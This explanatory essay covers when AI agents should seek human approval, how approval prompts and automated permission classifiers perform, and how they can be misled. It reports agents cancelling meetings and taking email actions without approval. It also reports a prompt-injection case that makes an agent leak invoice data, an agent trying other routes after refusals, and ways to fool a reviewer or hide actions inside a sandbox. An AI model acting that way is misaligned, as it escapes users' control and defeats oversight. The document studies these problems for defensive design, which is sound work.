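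By the same inequality, the agent should ask when its probability of error is above *c*/(*qL*). For a $4,000 payment, that threshold is 0.8 percent with the better supervisor, so an agent that is 99 percent sure should still ask. With the worse supervisor, the threshold is 4 percent. For a $200 invoice with the same 3 percent risk, asking even the better supervisor saves only $3, so the agent should pay without asking.

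The rule leaves out the reviewer's other kind of mistake, stopping a correct payment. If that happens to a fraction *r* of correct payments and costs *F* each time, asking is worthwhile only when *qpL* exceeds *c* + (1 − *p*)*rF*. Suppose the hypothetical supervisor stops 5 percent of correct payments, at a cost of $100 each in late fees and phone calls. That adds an average of $4.85 to the cost of each question, which doesn't change the decision for the better reviewer and further weakens the case for asking the worse one.

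The rule also assumes that each answer is useful only once. That is about right for a question of fact, such as whether 400 cartons arrived, but an answer about what the supervisor wants can settle many later cases. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the invented agent is wrong to count delivery charges as "small differences", and each wrongly paid charge costs $30. The expected loss on one invoice is $6 and asking costs $16, so an agent that applies the rule to one invoice at a time will never ask. But if 50 such invoices arrive in a year, one correct answer prevents an expected loss of $300.

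### The option of doing nothing

The agent could pay the invoice, ask first, or leave it alone. Horvitz (1999) treated all three options together in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email as the user opened it and offered to schedule any meeting the message implied. A text classifier, initially trained on about 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing.

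The choice follows from expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If *g* is the probability that the user wants the action, then

expected utility of an option = *g* × (its value if wanted) + (1 − *g*) × (its value if not wanted)

Horvitz put the values on a scale from 0 to 1. Here are some invented ones for the invoice agent, which has to decide whether the supervisor would want it to pay an unlisted delivery charge:

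| Option | Value if the supervisor wants it paid | Value if not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Leave unpaid | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The expected utility is *g* for paying the charge, 0.7 + 0.2*g* for asking, and 0.8 − 0.4*g* for leaving the charge unpaid. The agent should therefore ask when *g* is between about 17 and 87.5 percent, leave the charge unpaid when *g* is lower, and pay when it is higher.

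The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the supervisor is busy with other work and both values for asking fall by 0.15, the range in which the agent should ask shrinks to between 42 and 69 percent. If they fall by 0.25, asking is never the best choice. Horvitz similarly argued that unwanted actions annoy people more when they are concentrating on something else, so the program should need stronger evidence before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, and the program should act on weaker evidence.

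Unlike the cost rule, this scheme has no separate term for reviewer error. Whoever sets the value of asking has to allow for it, which is easy to forget. Users of LookOut could adjust the values themselves or set the two thresholds directly, which is probably more realistic for a busy accounts department.

LookOut also did less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a proposed meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. An invoice agent can similarly prepare a payment and leave it as a draft. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with a long message before the program offered to help, so he made LookOut wait longer in those cases. He reported no trial comparing LookOut's choices with those of a simpler program, so the paper is better evidence for the reasoning behind the design than for its benefit.

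If the user ignored its question, LookOut apologized and disappeared. This did no harm, because an unanswered offer to open a calendar changes nothing. In many business decisions, though, the harm grows while a question goes unanswered, and it often falls on other people.

### Electric Elves and the missing reply

A research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute faced this problem in 2000. *Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes the group's system of about 15 agents, which ran around the clock from June 1 of that year. Nine of the agents, each called Friday, worked for one person each. Friday tracked its user's location through the calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver outside it. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday sent a message to a phone or handheld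 computer asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without the user.

The agents also chose who would present at the weekly research meeting by holding an auction. Each Friday agent could bid for its user, stating whether the user was able and willing to speak. The agents also ordered lunch by fax, often enough that the owner of a local Subway restaurant talked about marketing to computers.

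In the first version, each Friday learned from its user's choices. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should decide such cases alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no rules, one for choosing the action and the other for choosing who should decide. Early tests went well.

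If a user didn't answer, a Friday agent that had learned to leave the decision to its user would wait indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether to start. The developers therefore added a time limit, so that Friday acted on its own if no reply came within five minutes.

That version led to failures that *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) calls dramatic. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples. It also volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's agent cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. Another agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It applied its learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance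 to everyone else.

The time limit failed because Friday had passed the decision to a person when it could not decide well itself, and five minutes without a reply did not improve its judgement. Leaving the decision with the person indefinitely also failed, because the delay caused the others more and more trouble. In both versions, the agent handed over the decision once and then followed a fixed rule, whatever was at stake.

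Scerri and colleagues accept that the decision trees might eventually have learned to balance all this, but only from a very large amount of training data. They also worked out that the five-minute rule does well when the agent's decisions are about as good as the user's, and very badly when the user's are ten times better. This explains why an agent following the rule could seem fine in ordinary use and then cancel a meeting with the director.

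### Asking with a deadline

The second version planned what to do if no answer came. Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy, meaning a sequence of steps that hand the decision to someone, take it back, or change the team's arrangements. For an agent that asks a person, waits until a deadline and then decides for itself, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) × (*Q*ₕ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)) d*t* + *S*(*T*) × (*Q*ₐ(*T*) − *W*(*T*))

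The integral covers the cases in which the person replies before the deadline. For each moment, it subtracts the loss from waiting from the value of the person's decision, then multiplies the result by the chance of a reply at that moment, and it adds up these products. The rest of the formula covers the cases in which no reply comes and the agent decides at the deadline.

Suppose the supplier has a truck ready to leave but won't release it until the $4,000 payment arrives. The supervisor is away from the desk and takes an hour on average to answer a message, as Electric Elves users did on handheld computers.

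| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | The deadline at which the agent stops waiting | For the agent to choose |
| *P*(*t*) | Probability density of a reply at time *t* | Average of 60 minutes, with the same chance in every minute |
| *S*(*T*) | Probability of no reply by the deadline (the integral of *P* from *T* onward) | e^(−*T*/60) |
| *Q*ₕ(*t*) | Expected value of the person's decision | −$60, since the supervisor catches half of the errors |
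| *Q*ₐ(*T*) | Expected value of the agent's own decision | −$120 |
| *W*(*t*) | Cost of having waited until time *t* | $0.01 × *t*², so $1 after 10 minutes and $36 after an hour |

To find the best deadline, the agent compares the expected benefit of waiting one more minute with the cost. In any given minute there is a 1 in 60 chance of a reply, and a reply improves the decision by $60, so waiting another minute is worth $1 on average. After *t* minutes, waiting costs a further 0.02*t* dollars a minute. That rate reaches $1 at 50 minutes, so the agent should stop waiting then.

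There is a 57 percent chance that the supervisor has replied by then. Cases with a reply add 0.57 × $60, or $34, to the average loss, and cases without one add 0.43 × $120, or $52. Waiting costs about $15 on average. Asking the question still takes $6 worth of attention, which the formula leaves out.

| Invented strategy | Loss from errors | Waiting | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | $120 | $0 | $0 | $120 |
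| Ask and wait as long as it takes | $60 | $72 | $6 | $138 |
| Ask, wait 50 minutes, then pay | $86 | $15 | $6 | $107 |

Asking with a deadline is better than not asking, which is better than asking and waiting indefinitely. If the supervisor were at the desk and answered in five minutes on average, the best deadline would be ten hours away and would hardly matter.

Deadlines help in this case because each minute of delay does more harm than the one before. If every minute did the same harm and the chance of a reply stayed constant, the case for waiting would be the same at every moment, so an agent that was right to start waiting would be right to continue. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which conflicts with the common habit of attaching a time limit to every question.

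The assumption of a constant chance of a reply is a weak point, though. A supervisor who hasn't answered for an hour may be on a plane, so silence is evidence that the remaining wait will be longer than average. The Electric Elves agents partly addressed this by tracking users' locations. Users answered a dialog box on their office computer in five minutes on average, but took about two days to decide whether they wanted to give a talk.

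### Buying time

An agent whose deadline is approaching can sometimes move the deadline. The agent Friday, for example, could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes, which annoyed people a little but gave the user time to answer or turn up. Scerri and colleagues model such a change in the team's plan by how much harm it causes and how far it sets back the clock used to calculate the harm from waiting. The change is worth making if it reduces the expected harm from waiting by more than the harm it causes.

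In the invented truck case, suppose the supplier offers after 50 minutes to keep the loading slot open for a fee. This returns the cost of waiting to its level at 20 minutes, so the agent can wait another half hour before a minute costs $1 again. The supervisor has a 39 percent chance of replying in that half hour. The average loss from errors falls from $120 to $96, while further waiting adds about $16. The extension is therefore worth nearly $8, so the agent should accept a fee of $5 but not one of $10.

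Delaying a decision helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the person is about to answer anyway or can't be reached. Repeated delays also do more harm, since colleagues who tolerate one delay resent the third. The second version of Electric Elves counted the delays and ruled out a fourth. It avoided the failure with the 50 small delays because one long postponement scored better than many short ones.

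An agent that doubts part of an invoice can pay the undisputed part and hold back the rest, if the supplier agrees. It can also wait without asking anyone, which Scerri and colleagues treat as a separate action for cases where the information will improve by itself. In the invented example, if the 20 missing cartons are probably in the yard and the invoice isn't due for three weeks, the agent can wait for tomorrow's warehouse scan to show whether they are there, without taking up the supervisor's time.

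### What the second version did

There are too many possible sequences of asking, waiting and postponing to work out each one by hand. The group used a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a problem by its states, the actions possible in each, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards along the way. An algorithm then finds the best action for every state in advance. Each meeting had about 2,800 states, mostly because the model divided time very finely. Chalupsky and colleagues describe one resulting plan in which the agent asks the user five minutes before the meeting, waits when it is due to start, and postpones it by 15 minutes if the user still hasn't arrived five minutes later.

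The best plan depended on the situation. For a small meeting when the user was in the office, Scerri and colleagues calculated an expected utility of 14.8 if the agent decided alone, −277 if it asked and waited forever, and 41.9 if it asked and then decided. The −277 is so low because they assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so its size is not very informative. For a large meeting that the user would attend only passively, when the user was away from the building, asking first was no better than deciding alone.

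Between June and December 2000, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes. The agents also picked the speaker in five of the seven auctions for presenters. People chose the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. One auction closed with four bids, so the process no longer stalled when half the group did not respond.

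The auctions also showed that an agent doesn't always need an elaborate decision process. The same meeting took place every week, delays did about the same harm, and bids followed much the same pattern, so one plan was best every time. The developers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited and then chose. When they ran both versions on logs of three past auctions, the closing times differed by a few hours over several days. A fixed rule may also be enough for the hypothetical invoice agent when it deals with routine suppliers.

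Scerri and colleagues report that the agents repeated none of the four dramatic failures after the change. The remaining mistakes were small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is encouraging, but the system's builders were among its roughly ten users and also judged the results. They did not compare it with another method over the same period.

They also report problems that better decisions about asking did not solve. Users felt they had less privacy because the agents tracked them all day and posted their locations on a web page. They worried about the credit card numbers the agents used to order lunch. Although the agents were supposed to fit in with people's habits, some users began arriving at meetings a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting for everyone.

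In one of their computer experiments, the researchers gradually raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. The agent asked its user in more situations at first, then in fewer as the penalty kept rising. When the penalty was low, mistakes about attendance did little harm, so the agent could decide alone. When it was very high, the agent couldn't risk a slow reply, so it also decided alone, even though its judgement was poor. An invoice agent that followed the same logic might ask least about the most urgent payments, and a fraudster can easily make a payment look urgent.

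Electric Elves partly remedied this by letting users forbid particular actions in particular situations. The planner then found the best plan that respected the ban. Some users banned their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required theirs to ask whenever the user was in the office at the start of a meeting. The equivalent rule for the invented company is that the agent never pays into a changed bank account without confirmation, however expensive the delay.

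Two of the project's simplifications matter more for companies today. The model assumed that a user who replied was always right, a catch rate of 100 percent, and it treated each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues point out that a person handed many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. A supervisor with 40 open questions from an invoice agent is slower and probably less careful, so each question the agent adds raises *c* and lowers *q*.

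### Whether agents know when they are unsure

All of these methods need an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong. The Electric Elves developers built theirs into the model by hand. An agent based on a language model could in principle supply its own estimate if it is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 3 in 100 of the payments it rates as 97 percent safe should turn out to be wrong.

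The most widely available figures on current models come from factual questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, and allows models to decline to answer. The firm calculates the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than declining or answering only in part. It calls this share the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" would describe it better.

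| Model | Share of wrong answers when unable to answer correctly | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

Models that are otherwise close competitors differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer, and knowing more does not explain the difference. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answers more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guesses on most of the rest. GPT-5.5 was a more extreme case in April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that it had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57 percent, but guessed on 86 percent of the questions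 it did not answer correctly. It therefore answered about 37 percent of all questions incorrectly and held back on only 6 percent.

A low guessing rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero. The benchmark's net score accounts for this by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48. Combined with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon answers about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, while Opus answers about 65 percent correctly and 17 percent wrongly.

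Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about 7 fewer right answers than Opus and about 13 fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade unless the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. The same figures give a closer approximation of *p* in the cost rule, the chance of error once the model has decided to answer. It is about 7 percent for Carbon and 21 percent for Opus.

Developers can change this behavior quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The later figure of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that the rate rose again, because the firm revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy. A company that sets its agent's limits based on one model's behavior should measure that behavior again when it switches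 to the next version.

### From questions to actions

Factual questions are only a proxy for actions. The benchmark tests knowledge stored in the model, while a working agent can look things up. But Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that introduced the test, points out that a model has to know what to search for. In its example, a model asked about MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, shouldn't search for "Multi Client Persistence". Similarly, an agent that misreads an abbreviation on an invoice can search confidently for the wrong order.

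Much of an invoice agent's uncertainty is also about things a quiz can't test. The agent can't determine from stored facts whether this supervisor counts delivery as a small difference, whether the cartons are in the yard, or whether the bank has processed a payment it never confirmed. An agent also has to take actions in sequence. If it has a 99 percent chance of getting each of 20 independent steps right, it has only an 82 percent chance of getting them all right. It can therefore be well calibrated about each step but far too confident about the whole job.

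The stakes also differ. On the benchmark, declining loses no points and a wrong answer loses as many as a right one gains, so to get a high net score a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. The invented agent with a good reviewer should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 0.8 percent. It therefore has to distinguish a payment that is 99.5 percent safe from one that is 97 percent safe, and a model could do very well on the benchmark without that ability.

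A direct test would have the agent estimate its chance of success before each task, then compare those estimates with the results. To test how the agent handles unclear instructions, some tasks should lack a necessary detail and others should be complete, because otherwise an agent that always asks would get a perfect score.

A company can run the first kind of test on its own work, but measuring a small error rate takes many cases. Suppose the invented agent gives each of 200 payments a 0.8 percent chance of error. If that estimate is accurate, about one or two payments will contain errors, and if the true rate is 3 percent, about six will. Chance could hide that difference. With 800 payments, the expected numbers are about 6 and 24, which are hard to confuse. The clerks also have to check all of those payments properly, including the ones nobody would otherwise have questioned.

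Estimating the risk of error can be worthwhile even if the agent's estimates are rough, because most of the value comes from separating risky cases from safer ones. Suppose 3 percent of the invented branch's 200 weekly payments of $4,000 are wrong, and the supervisor catches only one error in ten. Each question costs $16 but prevents an expected loss of only $12, so asking about every payment loses $800 a week. Now suppose the agent can pick out 20 payments with a 21 percent chance of error, leaving 180 with a 1 percent chance. The overall error rate is still 3 percent, but a question about one of the risky payments prevents an expected loss of $84. Asking about only those 20 gains $1,360 a week, even though the supervisor still catches only one error in ten.

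A company can estimate *p* from its own records instead of relying on the agent to judge its own uncertainty. For example, it can check how often payments to new suppliers or to recently changed accounts have turned out to be wrong, and require the agent to ask about every payment in a risky group. The Electric Elves developers did something similar when they put their own estimates into the model. This method works equally well whether the agent tends to guess or to hold back. It works least well for a new type of fraud, because the records contain no earlier cases of it.

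## Approving actions before they happen

Asking a supervisor for approval is worthwhile only if the supervisor catches enough errors. Agents usually ask through approval prompts, and several research groups have measured how often people reviewing these prompts catch bad actions. In the largest study, people missed most of the dangerous actions. Two leading AI companies now use a second model to answer many of the prompts.

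### What happens at a prompt

A language model can't make a payment or delete a file by itself. It writes a request to use a tool, with the details filled in, and the program around it carries it out. That program can first check the request against its permission rules. It runs the action if a rule allows it and refuses if a rule forbids it. Otherwise, it pauses and describes the action to a person, who can usually allow it once, allow all similar actions, or refuse. After a refusal, the agent can stop or try another way.

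Products differ in how closely they follow this sequence. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: always allow, needs approval, and blocked. Under "needs approval", it still created an email draft without asking, and explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without a prompt. An agent may therefore have taken actions that needed approval even if its supervisor saw no prompts.

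A refusal can also be ambiguous. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach. If the supervisor in the invented invoice case refuses a change to a supplier's bank details, the agent shouldn't send a one-off payment to the new account instead.

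### What a person must know to answer well

An action can look harmless in an approval prompt because the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has the job of reconciling invoices from suppliers. The user wants the outside auditor to receive the totals and nothing more. One supplier's note contains planted instructions (an attack known as prompt injection) that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt doesn't show that the file contains the invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

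To answer correctly, the person needs to know what the user originally authorized, what the agent is about to do, and how the earlier steps affect that action. Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that quotes the original instruction word for word and takes the tool, file and recipient from a log that the agent can't alter. The prompt then describes the combined effect in a sentence or two, with links to the logged events. In this case, the effect is that the attachment, which comes from raw invoice rows, would go to the auditor.

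They tested it on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe, and each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Description and exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
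| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the organized version. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 200 invoices a week, the extra 17 seconds per invoice would add nearly an hour to the hypothetical supervisor's work.

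Many real prompts show even less than the short description because they display a command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without prompting them.

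Salerno and colleagues would add to approval prompts whether the action can be undone, and how. Participants in their study already considered this when they decided. One interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes, but was still wary of requests to delete files and preferred to delete them personally. An approval prompt for a payment could state that the bank can't recall the money after a certain time.

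### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of prompts for individual actions but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans when asked to approve them.

A reviewer who approves 97 percent of requests may still be careful. If only 1 request in 100 should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. Better evidence of carelessness comes from reviewers' reports of their own habits and from tests that plant a bad request among good ones.

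In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent of those who answered questions about prompts said they read them carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. These answers are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

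Approving out of habit also makes past approvals a poor guide to what someone wants. Some systems learn from earlier decisions which actions to approve automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, in which case the system learns to repeat approvals that the person gave without much thought.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To test people's attention to approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, which took place in a custom-built environment, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know that the prompts mattered.

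People refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated check, described below, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People refused about 17 percent of the commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate didn't change with session length.

The check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people refused 6 that the check allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

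| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, raising detection from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A second reviewer usually helps more than this when the two make unrelated mistakes. If people had been equally good at spotting every kind of command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the check missed. They caught 6, so those commands seem to have been harder for people too.

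Under the cost rule for asking, a request to approve the hypothetical $4,000 payment would almost exactly break even at a catch rate of 13.6 percent. After 50 prompts, the company would lose money by asking.

That figure may not apply directly to a supervisor at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and someone who realized the environment was disposable could sensibly approve a deletion that would be alarming on a company server. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people at different points. The article doesn't list the commands or explain how Anthropic chose those points.

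Anthropic has a stake in this result because it sells the agent and gains when customers let it run for longer. It also tested its own check on the kind of command that the check is meant to block. However, Anthropic recorded the approvals, and the gap between the testers and the check is very large. If real supervisors caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would catch 41 percent, still less than half of the check's rate.

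Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and found it in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what was flagged, since flagging more harmless sessions in one group would lower its rate even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

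### What independent experiments find

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Approval prompts encourage a related error called anchoring, because they always present the agent's decision first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

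People seem less prone to automation bias when they have a stake in the outcome. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four studies that found no evidence of the bias used experts on tasks that matched their real work. This suggests that Anthropic's paid testers may have been less careful than professionals protecting their own systems.

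Yet in two independent experiments, people with nothing at stake did much better than those testers. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45 percent of unsafe requests even with the short description. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) reported an experiment in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, mostly involving email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action refused about 60 percent of those seven.

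That figure depends partly on what counts as a mistake. Nearly everyone allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call that nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome. Excluding that call, people refused 68 percent of the mistaken actions.

The difference from 13.6 percent probably has several causes. Bad requests made up half of the total in one experiment and 39 percent in the other, so participants had reason to be suspicious, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan described actions in plain language, which is easier to judge than a shell command. The participants in both independent experiments were there to review requests, whereas the testers had to review commands while trying to get coding work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that much of the difficulty comes from using an agent for one's own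 goal while also overseeing it. A supervisor in accounts payable might do better than the testers at reading a payment request, but bad requests would be rare there too.

Supervising an agent can also make people more cautious. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent, often because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But eight participants said they switched between reading the agent's written plan and watching its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

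A visible problem seems to restore people's attention better than another routine prompt does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but often missed those that didn't while remaining confident in the result. An approval prompt for a dangerous action usually looks like every other prompt, so it gives no such warning.

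### How an automated check decides

Anthropic calls its automated check auto mode. It has been the starting mode for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans since August 2026. It later became the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works.

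The check first applies fixed rules, which allow tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions the user has specifically allowed. It ignores user rules so broad that they would permit any code. It also lets the agent edit files inside the current project, because people can review and reverse those edits through version control, which stores earlier versions of each file.

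Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model used only to decide whether to block an action. It first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. This quick check flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. When it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The second check reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent.

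The classifier checks each action against what the user has authorized, and treats anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorized. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the tools' results, where planted instructions would appear. A separate scanner checks those results for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any, before the agent reads the content.

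In the invented invoice case, a check built like this would receive the supervisor's instructions and the agent's request to replace the supplier's bank account number. It wouldn't receive the email announcing the new account, so a forged email couldn't affect its decision. The supervisor never authorized a change of account, so the check should block the request. It would also block a genuine change, so someone would still have to find out whether the email was genuine.

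When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without evading the limit. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Letting the agent continue matters because most blocks may be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. A check that catches 83 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of the harmless ones would stop about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If a person had to review all 48, most of the prompts would again be for routine actions.

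Yan's experiment shows that people can wrongly approve actions that an automated check refers to them. In one version, a model reviewed the 18 actions, allowed 8 automatically and referred 10 to the participants. Those 10 included all 7 that went beyond the user's request, and the participants approved 46 percent of the 7.

### Work passed to other agents

An agent can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a task. This creates a loophole in any check that relies on the user's messages, because a subagent receives the main agent's instructions as though they came from the user. Suppose the invoice agent tells a subagent to update a supplier's bank details, which the user never requested. A check that covers only the subagent's session would treat the change as authorized.

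Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent hands work to a subagent, while the check can still compare the instruction with what the user said. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because something the subagent read along the way may have hijacked it. The first check can stop the handover, but the second only attaches a warning to the results.

### A second company's version

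OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how it works within the company. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

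Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval prompts make a system less secure. Users tire of them and switch the restrictions off, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that launches another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of the invented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. But testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a security guarantee. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent that conceals its purpose could do damage inside without review. Such an agent could also make a request that looks harmless.

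### Why consent is the hard part

Anthropic's earlier tests included 52 real cases in which its agent had tried to do more than an employee wanted. The complete check missed about nine of them, or 17 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The fast filter alone missed about 7 percent, so the slower reasoning that removed most false alarms also let through some dangerous actions.

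In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history to do it. The action is related to the request, but the user never agreed to lose the history. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change it tried outweighed the benefits.

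Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness independently in April. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. The check missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because 37 percent of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70 percent of those that exceeded the user's authority and wrongly blocked 32 percent of those that were permitted.

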